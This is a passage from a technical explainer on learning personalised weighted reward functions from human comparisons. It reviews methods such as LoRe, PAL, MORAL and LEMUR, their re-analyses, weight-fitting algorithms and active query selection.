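If everyone has the same preferences, a model that distinguishes between people has nothing to gain and generally needs more data. Barreto and colleagues prove a version of this and also work out how the data should be spread across people. Suppose $m$ people each answer $n$ comparisons. The gap between a model's loss on these comparisons and its loss on the whole population is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most about

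$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}.$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across one person's comparisons, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss across people. This is the leading term of the bound when $m$ is large. More comparisons per person reduce only the contribution of $V_{\text{within}}$, so with a fixed number of people the bound does not shrink to zero. If $V_{\text{within}}$ is four times $V_{\text{between}}$, then 10,000 comparisons from 100 people give a bound about 4.6 times as large as 10,000 comparisons from 10,000 people.

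A developer can learn almost nothing about a person's weights from a single comparison. A sensible compromise is to collect a few comparisons from each of many people to learn the components, and many comparisons from each person in a smaller group to test whether personal weights help.

Barreto and colleagues tested per-person weights on simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Their model learned its own components and fitted signed weights for each rater. With ten comparisons from a new rater, it predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. Fitting new weights to features from an ordinary shared model worked no better than not adapting. Opposed tastes may cancel out in the pooled data, which would leave a shared model with little training signal for the features that people disagree about.

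A more realistic test used existing reward models in place of people. It included only examples on which at least three of the eight or ten models disagreed with the majority. Personal weights matched or beat a shared reward in most cases, but leaving out the examples with more agreement favoured personal weights.

### Learning the components and the weights together

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, gives each user their own softmax weights over components that all users share. In their experiments, a frozen reward model turned each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and each component was a linear function of those numbers. Training fits the components and all existing users' logits together, but fits only the logits for a new user. During joint training, each user's average loss counts equally, however many comparisons they answered. Every user's reward function therefore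 lies inside a shape whose corners are the components, such as a triangle when there are three.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, uses the same idea. It describes each person by an *ideal point*, the response they would like best, and they prefer whichever option is closer to it. PAL learns $K$ prototypes and treats each person's ideal point as a weighted average of them, with weights on the simplex. Suppose one prototype is a 50-word summary and the other is a 150-word one. Someone with equal weights has an ideal of 100 words, so they prefer a 90-word summary to a 140-word one.

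If the reward is minus the squared distance from the ideal point, averaging the points gives the same difference in reward between two summaries as averaging the rewards, because the weights sum to one. With length measured in tens of words, the shorter summary scores $81 - 16 = 65$ higher under the first prototype, and the longer one scores $36 - 1 = 35$ higher under the second. On average, the shorter summary leads by 15, which is also its lead under the person's own ideal point, $16 - 1 = 15$. In this version of PAL, a network transforms the points after averaging them, so the equivalence holds only if that transformation is linear. Bose and colleagues show that PAL's other version, in which the ideal points depend on the prompt, is a special case of LoRe.

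### LoRe's results and their correction

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe beat every alternative they tried. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with language models, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, compared with 64.9% for PAL.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found a fault in the code released with LoRe. The code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, so the rejected text reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone, in both the training and test data. When they formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the frozen reward model without any fitting. They also found that the code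 had used part of an internal layer in place of the frozen model's reward direction.

According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with the LoRe team indicates that the formatting fault explains the higher published accuracies. Some of the pattern remains puzzling, because the published PRISM figure was 71.0%, not 98%, and the punctuation should have helped a shared reward just as much. Even so, the 71.0% is no longer good evidence for personal weights, and neither is LoRe's result on new PRISM users with about four comparisons each.

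A separate re-run supports the same conclusion. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) trained LoRe and a shared reward on the same datasets. They used a smaller network and trained all of it.

| Dataset | Shared reward, as Bose and colleagues report | LoRe, as Bose and colleagues report | Shared reward, as Lee and colleagues report | LoRe, as Lee and colleagues report |
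|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 86.4% | 93.8% | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per user | 63.7% | 66.5% | 60.9% | 61.7% |
| PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% | 60.1% | 60.0% |

The re-run used a different network, so it is not an exact replication. But LoRe's advantage disappears on two of the datasets and shrinks to less than a point on the Reddit summaries.

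### Simplex weights against signed weights

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

$$w_u = \bar w + \delta_u.$$

The weights can be positive or negative, and separate penalties limit the size of the shared reward and of each person's departure from it. To see whether the sign matters, the researchers created 60 synthetic users with known tastes, who all judged the same pool of responses. On 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two users had opposite preferences.

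With one component, LoRe predicted 50.9% of the held-out choices, about the same as a coin toss, while signed weights predicted 89.0%. A softmax over a single component always returns a weight of 1, so LoRe gave every user the same reward function. Signed weights let one user's reward be the reverse of another's. With two components, LoRe reached 88.8%. It could learn a component $v$ and its opposite $-v$, which together give the reward $(w_1 - w_2)\,v$, where $w_1 - w_2$ can be positive or negative.

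In general, the simplex constraint costs at most one extra component. Suppose a person's signed weights are 0.8 and −0.3. Add a third component equal to minus the sum of the first two. Then

$$0.8\,r_1 - 0.3\,r_2 = 1.1\,r_1 + 0\,r_2 + 0.3\,(-r_1 - r_2).$$

Dividing by 1.4 gives simplex weights of 0.786, 0 and 0.214, and multiplying the scale factor by 1.4 restores the original predictions. However, a reader can't tell from these weights that the person dislikes the second component. For named components, it is clearer to add the opposite of any that people disagree about, such as thoroughness alongside brevity.

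Signed weights also did better on real choices. Community Alignment is a dataset of comparisons by people in five countries. The frozen reward model predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices in the subset that Eldagla and colleagues used. With five or more components, their signed-weight method scored about 67% and LoRe about 61%. They attribute this gap to regularisation, not to the simplex constraint. LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons, which suggests it had memorised them, while their method fitted 72.5%. With one component, LoRe had less room to memorise and came within half a point of the frozen model.

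This explanation is plausible, but the two methods also differ in how they optimise the weights and how much each person's data counts. A run with simplex weights and the new penalties would test it better. For now, the evidence against the simplex comes only from cases where people have opposing tastes and there are too few components to express both sides.

### What personal weights added on real data

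To test whether the personal parts $\delta_u$ help, Eldagla and colleagues fitted the whole model to Community Alignment, then set every $\delta_u$ to zero and measured accuracy again. Including the personal parts changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so all of the method's gain over the frozen model came from the shared part $\bar w$. The result held when they removed the penalty on $\delta_u$, and when they looked only at people with at least 200 comparisons.

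Fitting a personal part of the weights didn't help new users either. It lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.4% with five comparisons and to 66.1% with 50. The shared weights worked about as well for these users as for those in the training data.

Chen and colleagues had found something similar on Reddit summaries, where PAL's accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. But when they edited images to create two groups of users who preferred different colour filters, PAL reached 95.2% and a shared reward only 75.4%. They suspect that ordinary preference datasets contain little disagreement to learn from, because annotators follow strict instructions and some projects keep only those who agree with the researchers.

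Their figures for Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between images, show how little personal weights can improve on shared ones. Of the 12,487 training pairs labelled by different users, only 701, or 5.6%, had conflicting labels. If each of those pairs has two labels, a shared reward must get one of them wrong, which amounts to 2.8% of all the labels. Perfect personal weights could gain no more than that. Asking several people to judge the same pairs is therefore a good first step, because it reveals the largest possible gain before anyone trains a model.

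The method of Lee and colleagues does a little better than a shared reward on PRISM, at 61.8% compared with 60.1%. It represents each person as a bell-shaped distribution, wider when their choices are few or inconsistent, and applies a softmax to the distances between this distribution and $K$ learned reference distributions. A new user's weights take 0.6 milliseconds to compute, while methods that fit weights by gradient descent take around 100. The training loss also lowers the model's confidence when the components disagree. If $\mu$ is the weighted reward difference and $v$ is the weighted variance of the component differences around it, the predicted probability is

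$$P = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

In the ibuprofen example with shared weights, $\mu$ is 0.65 and $v$ is about 14, so the chance that a person prefers the careful response falls from 66% to 56%. Much of the method's success may come from this change to the loss. When Lee and colleagues restored the ordinary loss, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, lower than with the shared reward, even though each person still had their own weights.

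These results don't show that people in PRISM or Community Alignment want the same things. Eldagla and colleagues say their result can't rule out individual preferences that are weaker than the ones they planted in their tests or encoded differently. They used a single frozen reward model and looked only for preferences that are linear in its internal representation. If that representation doesn't distinguish a dry joke from a silly one, no weights on top of it can capture a preference for one over the other. PRISM also has few comparisons per person.

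### Reading the weights on learned components

A weight of 0.6 on helpfulness has a meaning because the helpfulness component existed before the fit. When a method learns the components and the weights together, different pairs of components and weights can describe exactly the same reward functions. Suppose LoRe has learned components $a$ and $b$, and two users, Cara and Dev, have the weights in the first row:

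| First component | Second component | Cara's weights | Dev's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b$ | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| $1.5a - 0.5b$ | $1.5b - 0.5a$ | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| $0.6a + 0.4b$ | $0.3a + 0.7b$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Every row gives Cara the reward $0.6a + 0.4b$ and Dev the reward $0.3a + 0.7b$, so no comparison could tell the rows apart. Yet the second row makes them look quite similar, and the last makes them look like opposites. (A softmax can only come close to the last row.)

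Signed weights allow even more possibilities. Eldagla and colleagues point out that multiplying the components by any invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse changes no predictions. For instance, if the components are $a$ and $a + b$, Dev's weights become −0.4 and 0.7, and he seems to dislike $a$. The simplex rules out this description because every user has to lie between the components, but it still allows any components that have all the users between them. A penalty on the components might favour one description, but that choice would reflect the penalty and not the users.

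A person's complete reward function doesn't have this problem, because it is the same in every row. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only complete reward functions, such as the shared one. Even these are hard to put into words. When they fitted the shared reward separately to two halves of the users, the two versions' scores had a correlation of 0.92, but their directions in the frozen model's representation had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 would mean the same direction.

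Labels for directions can be unreliable too. The researchers gave two language models identical instructions to write examples of repetitive and non-repetitive text, then used each model's examples to find a direction for "repetition". The two directions were partly opposite.

For this reason, it is safer to describe a person's fitted reward by how it scores responses. The developer can write pairs of responses that differ in one respect, such as tone or length, and report which one the reward scores higher and by how much. These results don't depend on how the model divides the reward into components.

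### Tests that justify personal weights

Before giving each person their own weights, a developer should compare personal and shared weights on held-out choices. Both models need the same components, data and amount of tuning, because it is easy to mistake a difference in regularisation for a difference between people, as LoRe's memorisation shows. One way to compare them is to set each $\delta_u$ to zero. Fitting the shared weights from scratch is also worthwhile, because weights fitted alongside personal ones may not be the best a shared model can do.

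Another useful comparison is to score each person's choices with somebody else's weights. If a stranger's weights do as well as the person's own, the gain over an older model must come from better components and not from fitting the weights to that person. Eldagla and colleagues ran this test with reward functions fitted to individual users. On the synthetic users, a person's own reward function beat that of another person chosen at random by about 40 percentage points. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

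The developer can also run both comparisons on trained policies. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes an experiment with two simulated personas and 29 reward functions for summaries. The researchers inferred weights for each persona and trained a policy on each set. Each persona preferred its own policy to the other persona's and to one trained on equal weights. Simulated personas have distinct tastes by design, so the result shows that inferred weights can affect a policy's behaviour, but not that real users differ as much.

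If these tests find no benefit, the developer can check whether the method could have found one by planting a known preference in the real data. Eldagla and colleagues divided PRISM's users into two groups, altered the representations of the responses, and gave the groups opposite preferences along one direction. Their method predicted 54% of the held-out choices without a planted signal and 83% with a signal half as large as the typical difference between two responses. That signal is strong, and the only other one they tried was eight times larger. A more informative test would start with a very weak signal and increase it until the method detects it, which would show how large a real difference between people could go unnoticed.

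The choices in the planted data must also be impossible to predict without knowing who made them. If each synthetic user judged responses written for that user, a shared reward could be fitted to features of those responses and would appear to capture everyone's preferences. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this by having all their synthetic users judge the same pool of responses.

Finally, the size of the test set limits how small a gain the developer can detect. If personal and shared weights disagree about 10% of 9,000 held-out pairs, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, or more if errors on the same person's choices are correlated. A true gain of 0.5 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from no gain.

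## Other ways to learn the weights

A softmax gives every component a positive weight, and its gradient changes small weights slowly. Weights can be non-negative and sum to one without either property. Other methods fit the same weighted reward to the same comparisons without these problems. Some also allow negative weights or track how uncertain the weights are.

### Projection and sparsemax

If the unconstrained numbers are 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2, softmax turns them into weights of about 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. *Projection* returns the nearest point on the simplex, which is 0.7, 0.3 and 0. It subtracts the same amount from every number and replaces negative results with zero, with the amount set so that the results sum to one. Here the amount is (0.9 + 0.5 − 1)/2 = 0.2. The third number is below 0.2, so its weight is zero.

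Projected gradient descent projects the weights onto the probability simplex after every step. *Sparsemax* keeps the logits but turns them into weights by projection instead of a softmax, so it can be the last layer of a network, as a softmax can. A gating network with a sparsemax could give harmlessness a weight of exactly zero when someone asks how many millilitres are in three cups.

For sparsemax, let $S$ be the set of components with positive weight and $\bar d_S$ the plain average of their differences. Then

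$$\frac{\partial (w\cdot d)}{\partial \theta_k} = \begin{cases} d_k - \bar d_S & \text{if } k \text{ is in } S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The sparsemax gradient lacks the factor $w_k$ found in the softmax gradient, so a small positive weight moves as easily as a large one. But a weight of zero doesn't move, which can make the fit worse. In the comparison from the worked softmax step, $d = (2, -1, 0.5)$, with equal weights, $\beta = 1$ and a step size of 1, projected gradient descent and sparsemax both move the weights to (0.783, 0, 0.217). If the next comparison has $d = (-2, 1, -0.5)$, only the second component favours the chosen response. Projected gradient descent then gives that component all the weight. Sparsemax leaves it at zero and moves the weights to (0.151, 0, 0.849), because the third component favours the rejected response less strongly than the first does.

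If the developer fits one list of logits by plain gradient descent, a component that reaches zero under sparsemax stays at zero, because its logit stays fixed while the amount that the projection subtracts can only rise. Smaller steps make a component less likely to reach zero early, and a squared penalty on the logits can bring one back. In a gating network, training on other prompts can also bring it back.

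### Multiplicative updates

The multiplicative update, also known as *exponentiated gradient*, changes how a step measures distance. From the current weights $w$, it moves to the weights $w'$ on the simplex that minimise

$$-\beta(1-P)\, w'\cdot d \;+\; \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_k w'_k \ln\frac{w'_k}{w_k}.$$

The first term approximates the loss on one comparison by a straight line. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a penalty for moving away from the current weights, and $\eta$ is the step size. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the requirement that the weights sum to one, gives

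$$-\beta(1-P)\,d_k + \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{w'_k}{w_k} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $w'_k$ and choosing $\lambda$ so that the weights sum to one gives the update:

$$w'_k = \frac{w_k\, e^{\eta\beta(1-P)d_k}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta\beta(1-P)d_j}}.$$

This adds $\eta\beta(1-P)\,d_k$ to each logit, whereas gradient descent through a softmax adds $\eta\beta(1-P)\,w_k(d_k - w\cdot d)$. Subtracting $w \cdot d$ from every $d_k$ would shift all the logits equally and leave the weights unchanged, so the two updates differ in effect only because of the factor $w_k$.

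In the worked example, $1 - P$ is 0.378. The update multiplies the three equal weights by 2.13, 0.69 and 1.21, then divides each result by their total. The table compares the new weights with those from the other methods. It also shows the same step starting with almost no weight on the first component.

| Method | From 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | From 0.010, 0.495, 0.495 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent through a softmax | 0.398, 0.273, 0.329 | 0.010, 0.394, 0.596 |
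| Multiplicative update | 0.529, 0.170, 0.300 | 0.031, 0.293, 0.675 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.783, 0, 0.217 | 0.675, 0, 0.325 |

A step size of 1 is too large for projection here, and a developer would tune each method separately, but the differences near an edge remain after tuning. Suppose one of three components has a weight of 0.01, the other two split the rest equally, and the small component should gain weight because its gradient exceeds theirs by 1. With a step size of 0.1, projection raises the weight by 0.067, the multiplicative update by 0.001 and gradient descent through a softmax by 0.000015. The change doesn't depend on the current weight under projection. It is proportional to the weight under the multiplicative update and to the weight's square under the softmax.

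The multiplicative update also shrinks the weights of useless components faster, though neither method brings them exactly to zero. If a component's gradient lags by 0.1, its weight falls from 0.1 to 0.001 in about 46 steps of size 1, whereas the softmax takes several thousand.

With fixed components, all these methods except sparsemax converge to the same weights, because the loss is convex in the weights. The choice of method affects the running time and whether the output contains exact zeros. Non-negative logistic regression is the simplest option for learning a single set of weights. The multiplicative update is more useful when the weights have to keep changing as new comparisons arrive, since a component that lost its weight earlier can recover quickly.

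### Signed weights

Dropping the lower bounds from the regression allows negative weights. These can reveal that a component has the wrong sign and let people with opposite tastes share one component. The fit remains convex.

Signed coefficients are harder to report as shares. Dividing coefficients of 1.2, −0.9 and 0.1 by their sum gives 3, −2.25 and 0.25, which can't be read as shares of influence. It is better to divide by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 0.55, −0.41 and 0.05 and a scale factor of 2.2. The developer can then report that brevity has 41% of the total influence and counts against a response.

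Components that nearly duplicate each other are a bigger problem. If two components almost always agree, weights of 5 and −4 predict nearly the same choices as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. But if training produces a response that scores 0.3 higher on the first component and 0.1 higher on the second, the reward rises by 1.1 with weights of 5 and −4 and by only 0.2 with equal weights. With the unequal weights, a policy could earn a lot of reward by widening the gap between two measures of the same thing. A squared penalty on the weights reduces this risk, and requiring them to be non-negative rules it out.

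A developer who wants to use a softmax but isn't sure whether a component's weight should be positive or negative can add a negative copy of that component. For example, if the components are helpfulness, harmlessness, brevity and minus brevity, with softmax weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.18, then brevity has an effective weight of 0.02 − 0.18 = −0.16. If every component has a negative copy, the effective weights can be any signed numbers whose absolute values sum to at most one.

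Only the difference between the two copies' weights matters. Adding the same amount to both cancels out, apart from a rescaling that $\beta$ can absorb, so the data no longer determine the scale factor. The copies also change the starting point, because equal logits now give brevity an effective weight of zero. Their main advantage is that the developer decides which components people can reverse, for example by giving a negative copy to brevity but not to harmlessness. A regression with lower bounds on only some of the coefficients gives the same control with fewer parameters.

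### Keeping a distribution over weights

A Bayesian fit applies Bayes' rule to whole weight vectors. It turns a *prior* distribution, $p(w)$, into a *posterior* distribution that takes the observed choices into account:

$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(\beta\, w\cdot d_i).$$

In the 60/40 example, every comparison had $d = (1, -1)$ and people chose the first response 60% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform prior on the first weight:

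| Comparisons | Best-fitting weight | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.703 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The best fit is the same after 10 comparisons as after 100, although ten choices are weak evidence. The posterior mean stays closer to equal weights until there is more data. (A credence that the first component is correct would instead run to a corner.)

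Training a policy on the expected reward requires only the posterior mean of the weights. The reward is linear in the weights, so its average over the posterior equals the reward computed with the mean weights. The spread of the posterior is useful for reporting uncertainty and for deciding what to ask next.

Bayesian Pairwise Merging, the method in *The Missing Coefficients*, applies this to one person at a time. The researchers had already trained a separate model for each reward function: 29 for summarising radiology reports, 21 for captioning images and 16 for writing stories. They average those models' parameters in the proportions given by the posterior mean. The prior is a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution over the simplex, with one parameter $s$ for all the components. At $s = 1$ every point is equally likely, and smaller values favour the edges and corners. The researchers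 set $s$ to about 0.20 for radiology, 0.25 for captions and 0.99 for stories before collecting any choices.

They also infer a temperature $\tau$, which is one over the scale factor $\beta$, so the fit has no fixed cap on confidence. Before fitting, they divide each comparison's differences by the largest one in absolute value. The ibuprofen pair, with differences of −2, 6 and −2, becomes −0.33, 1 and −0.33. A pair with differences a tenth as large would become the same numbers, so the method can't learn that people choose more consistently when the differences are larger.

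Language models played the users, with personas such as an emergency doctor or an editor of children's picture books. The same model and persona supplied the choices and judged the results on new inputs. After 100 choices, the merged models won the following percentages of decided comparisons:

| Bayesian Pairwise Merging against | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
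| Equal weights | 91.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| Softmax of regression coefficients | 74.9 | 72.1 | 57.3 |
| Best-fitting weights on the simplex | 28.4 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| Signed weights | 24.3 | 15.6 | 33.2 |

The Bayesian method beats equal weights on every task, so the choices clearly contain useful information. But the ordinary best fit, which uses the same model of choices without the priors, beats the posterior mean on every task, though by a smaller margin after 500 choices. Signed weights do even better on captions and stories, and roughly tie with the Bayesian method on radiology summaries after 500 choices.

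Some of the advantage of signed weights may come from personas who dislike what a component rewards. For example, one of the captioning rewards is a reading-difficulty score, but the picture-book editor wants captions that a six-year-old can read aloud. The signed method also merged the models differently, but the gap remained when both methods used the same merging rule.

The method in the table's second row fits an unconstrained regression and then applies a softmax to its coefficients. This is an easy mistake to make, and it is not the same as fitting softmax weights. Dividing coefficients of 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4 by their sum gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but applying a softmax to them gives 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09. If the same person chose less consistently and the coefficients were a tenth as large, dividing by the sum would give the same weights as before, while the softmax would give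 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The method's poor results are therefore not evidence against softmax weights fitted in the usual way.

The Bayesian method's advantage is steadier weights. The researchers fitted each persona three times on different samples of 100 choices and added up the absolute differences between the fitted weights, a total that can't exceed 2. Depending on the task, the average total was between 0.31 and 0.47 for the posterior mean and between 0.81 and 0.98 for the best fit. Steadiness alone is easy to achieve, since using equal weights every time would give a total of zero.

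The uncertainty estimates also warrant caution, because with dozens of components and few choices, they mostly reflect the developer's prior. In simulations that drew the true weights from the method's prior, intervals meant to contain the true values of $w/\tau$ 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after 10 choices and 89.2% after 25. Intervals from the prior alone did about as well. Across a wider set of simulations with 10 to 100 choices, the intervals for the weights were 92% to 100% as wide as the prior's. When the researchers doubled $s$ in the fitted prior, coverage fell to between 71% and 77%.

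### Choosing the next comparison

If the developer can choose which pairs people see, far fewer comparisons may be enough. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* treats learning the weights as a search. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the next question should cut what remains roughly in half.

With two components, this is a binary search on $w_1$. Suppose a person's true weights are 0.6 and 0.4. A pair with $d = (1, -1)$ tests whether $w_1$ is above 0.5. They choose the first response, so $w_1$ is above 0.5. A pair with $d = (1, -3)$ then tests whether it is above 0.75, and a pair with $d = (3, -5)$ tests whether it is above 0.625. They choose the second response both times, so $w_1$ is between 0.5 and 0.625. Seven answers would narrow the range to less than 0.01.

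With more components, the remaining region is a many-sided shape, and each cut passes through its centre. The framework has two definitions of the centre. The analytic centre depends on distances to the existing cuts and is good enough for a few components. The volumetric centre is more complex but removes more volume per question, so it is worth using when the number of questions must be kept low. In both cases, the number of questions grows in proportion to $n \log(nR/\varepsilon)$, where $n$ is the number of components, $R$ is the size of the starting box and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. A starting box containing only positive numbers gives non-negative weights, and one from −1 to 1 for every component allows signed weights.

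For ten components and a starting size of 1, tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about a third more questions. With a fixed sample of inconsistent choices, reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

The search is this efficient because it assumes that people never make mistakes. A person who follows the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$ would give all three of the answers above correctly only about 20% of the time, because each question offers a trade-off to which they are nearly indifferent. One wrong answer permanently rules out the true weights. The answers can never contradict one another, which is presented as an advantage of the framework, but it also means that they can't reveal a mistake. Larger differences make mistakes less likely. With $d = (10, -10)$, the same person would answer the opening question correctly 88% of the time.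 The framework also requires pairs to be constructed from scratch, which is easy for journeys described by minutes and dollars but harder for medical answers that must differ by exactly three points of harmlessness. The framework is presented without experiments.

A posterior allows for mistakes, because an unlikely answer lowers the probability of some weights without excluding them. The developer can then choose the pair whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most. Let $P_w$ be the chance that the person picks the first response if their weights are $w$, let $\bar P$ be the average of $P_w$ over the posterior, and let $H$ be the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. The expected information from the answer is

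$$I = H(\bar P) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(P_w)\big].$$

The first term is large when the developer can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if they knew the weights. A good question is therefore one whose answer differs between plausible weights, but which the developer could predict confidently if they knew the weights.

Suppose the weights are either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), with equal probability. For a pair with $d = (3, -3)$, the chance that the person picks the first response is 92% under the first weights and 8% under the second, so the answer gives 0.59 bits of information about the weights. For two identical responses, the chance is 50% under both, so the answer gives no information. But $\bar P$ is 50% for both pairs, so choosing pairs only by how unpredictable the answer is would rank them equally.

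### MORAL

Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, combined a posterior over weights with active choice of comparisons while a policy was still learning. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations from each expert. For each one, train a policy to imitate the demonstrations and a second network to tell the two apart. The second network supplies that expert's reward function.
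2. Divide each reward function by the absolute value of the average return, or total reward, that the imitating policy earns on it.
3. Start with a uniform prior over non-negative weight vectors of length at most one.
4. Train a new policy on the weighted reward, using the average weights under the current distribution.
5. During training, sample pairs of the policy's own trajectories, and save the pair with the highest value of $\min(\bar P, 1 - \bar P)$.
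6. Show that pair to a person, update the distribution with the answer, and go back to step 4.

The division in step 2 keeps a single answer from changing the posterior too much. A trajectory's reward is a sum over many time steps, so two trajectories could easily differ by 50 points. Without the division, one answer would then rule out almost half of the weights with near certainty. In step 3, the vectors don't have to sum to one, so their length acts as a scale factor with an upper limit.

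The rule in step 5 is meant to pick the pair whose answer will remove the most probability from the distribution, whichever trajectory is preferred. In practice it picks the pair with $\bar P$ closest to 50%, so it has the weakness described above and would accept two identical trajectories. The policy's trajectories usually differ, which probably makes this less of a problem.

The experiments used small grid worlds with simulated experts. In one, six people are lost in a burning room, and the policy earns a hand-written reward for standing at a fire extinguisher. A second reward function, for saving people, was learned from 50 demonstrations. The simulated expert always preferred the trajectory that saved more people and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. A weighted sum can reproduce this strict priority because an episode lasts only 75 steps, so a large enough weight on saving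 people outweighs any amount of time at the extinguisher.

After 10 queries, the policy made a reasonable trade-off, consistently saving everyone but spending less time on the fire. After 25, it had converged and closely matched the expert's preferences, saving 5.8 people on average and spending about 40 steps at the extinguisher. A method that learned one reward function from comparisons alone used 1,000 queries, saved 5.6 people and spent about 12 steps at the extinguisher. That method had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward, so most of the reduction in queries may come from starting with good components.

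The other grid world contains packages to deliver, people to help, tiles to clean and vases to avoid. Peschl and colleagues varied the simulated expert's priorities, and with 25 queries per run, most policies came close to the requested ratios. The match kept improving as the number of actively chosen queries grew, while 50 random queries did worse than 25. Replacing 10% of the answers with random ones sharply increased the error. Even with 30% random answers, active queries did slightly better than random queries with perfect answers.

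They also tried to corrupt the policy by always preferring the trajectory that broke more vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training. Both experts had avoided vases, so both reward functions discouraged breaking them, and no combination with non-negative weights could encourage it. Signed weights would have made the attack possible. The protection has limits, because the delivery reward ignored vases, and policies that gave that reward more weight broke more of them.

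### A re-run that collapsed

Four years later, *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng et al., 2026) rebuilt MORAL as a baseline for harder control problems. One of them, MO-Cheetah, has a simulated running robot and two simulated teachers. One teacher weights the environment's two reward components 0.6 and 0.4 and prefers speed. The other weights them 0.4 and 0.6 and prefers a slow gait that saves energy. The learned weights collapsed even though the re-run allowed 5,000 queries, 200 times as many as in the grid worlds.

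Adikari and colleagues attribute the collapse to the posterior, not to the algorithm that trained the policy, because their newer algorithm earned higher returns than the one MORAL originally used. Those returns make it unlikely that they handicapped the baseline, but they don't explain the collapse.

At least two explanations are plausible. First, the data may have barely determined how to split the weight between the teachers' reward functions, which would have a correlation of 0.92 if the two underlying components varied independently and by the same amount. Second, the limit on the length of the weight vector could have pushed weight towards one component, as fixing $\beta$ too low does in an ordinary fit. Neither problem would have shown up in the grid worlds, where the reward functions measured clearly different things and there were few answers.

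MORAL's returns on a hopping robot rose and then steadily declined. Adikari and colleagues attribute the decline to the frozen reward functions, which become unreliable as the policy moves away from the demonstrations, a problem that better weights would not fix.

LEMUR doesn't learn weights between teachers. It learns a reward function from each teacher's comparisons and trains six policies, each with its own point on the simplex. The teachers then pick the policy they like best. In a test on MO-Cheetah, six fixed, evenly spaced points worked about as well as points that the algorithm adjusted during training. But an even grid is only practical for a few components, because a spacing of 0.2 takes 6 policies for two components, 21 for three and 2,002 for ten.

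LEMUR beat MORAL in every environment, but the comparison favoured it. LEMUR was scored using whichever of its six policies was best for each teacher, while MORAL had only one policy. The result is stronger evidence for giving people a choice of policies than against learning weights.

The same experiments also suggest that choosing questions carefully helps modestly while the reward functions are still being learned. Choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger improved returns only slightly. Showing teachers longer clips helped more. When the researchers acted as teachers, each labelled 200 pairs in under 30 minutes, so asking more questions may take less effort than choosing them well.

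### Comparing the methods

| Method | Exact zeros | Recovery of a weight near zero | Uncertainty about the weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with gradient descent | No | Very slow | Only by resampling and refitting | Low, and works inside a network |
| Projected gradient descent | Yes | Fast, even from zero | Only by resampling and refitting | Low, with one sort per step |
| Sparsemax | Yes | Fast above zero, but may never recover from zero | Only by resampling and refitting | Low, and works inside a network |
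| Multiplicative updates | No | Moderate | Only by resampling and refitting | Low |
| Non-negative regression | Yes | Not a problem with a standard solver | Only by resampling and refitting | Lowest for one set of weights |
| Signed regression | Rarely | Not a problem, as zero is not a boundary | Ordinary standard errors | Lowest, but needs a penalty when components overlap |
| Posterior over weights | Not in the mean | Not a problem if the sampler runs long enough | Yes, but sensitive to the prior when data are scarce | Thousands of samples per fit |
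| Cutting the region of possible weights | Not usually | None after a wrong answer | A region that ignores mistakes | Few questions, but each pair is made to order |

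## Training a policy on the weighted reward

Once a developer has settled on weights, the weighted reward is a single reward function, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train a policy on it. The objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model that training started from. For one prompt $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

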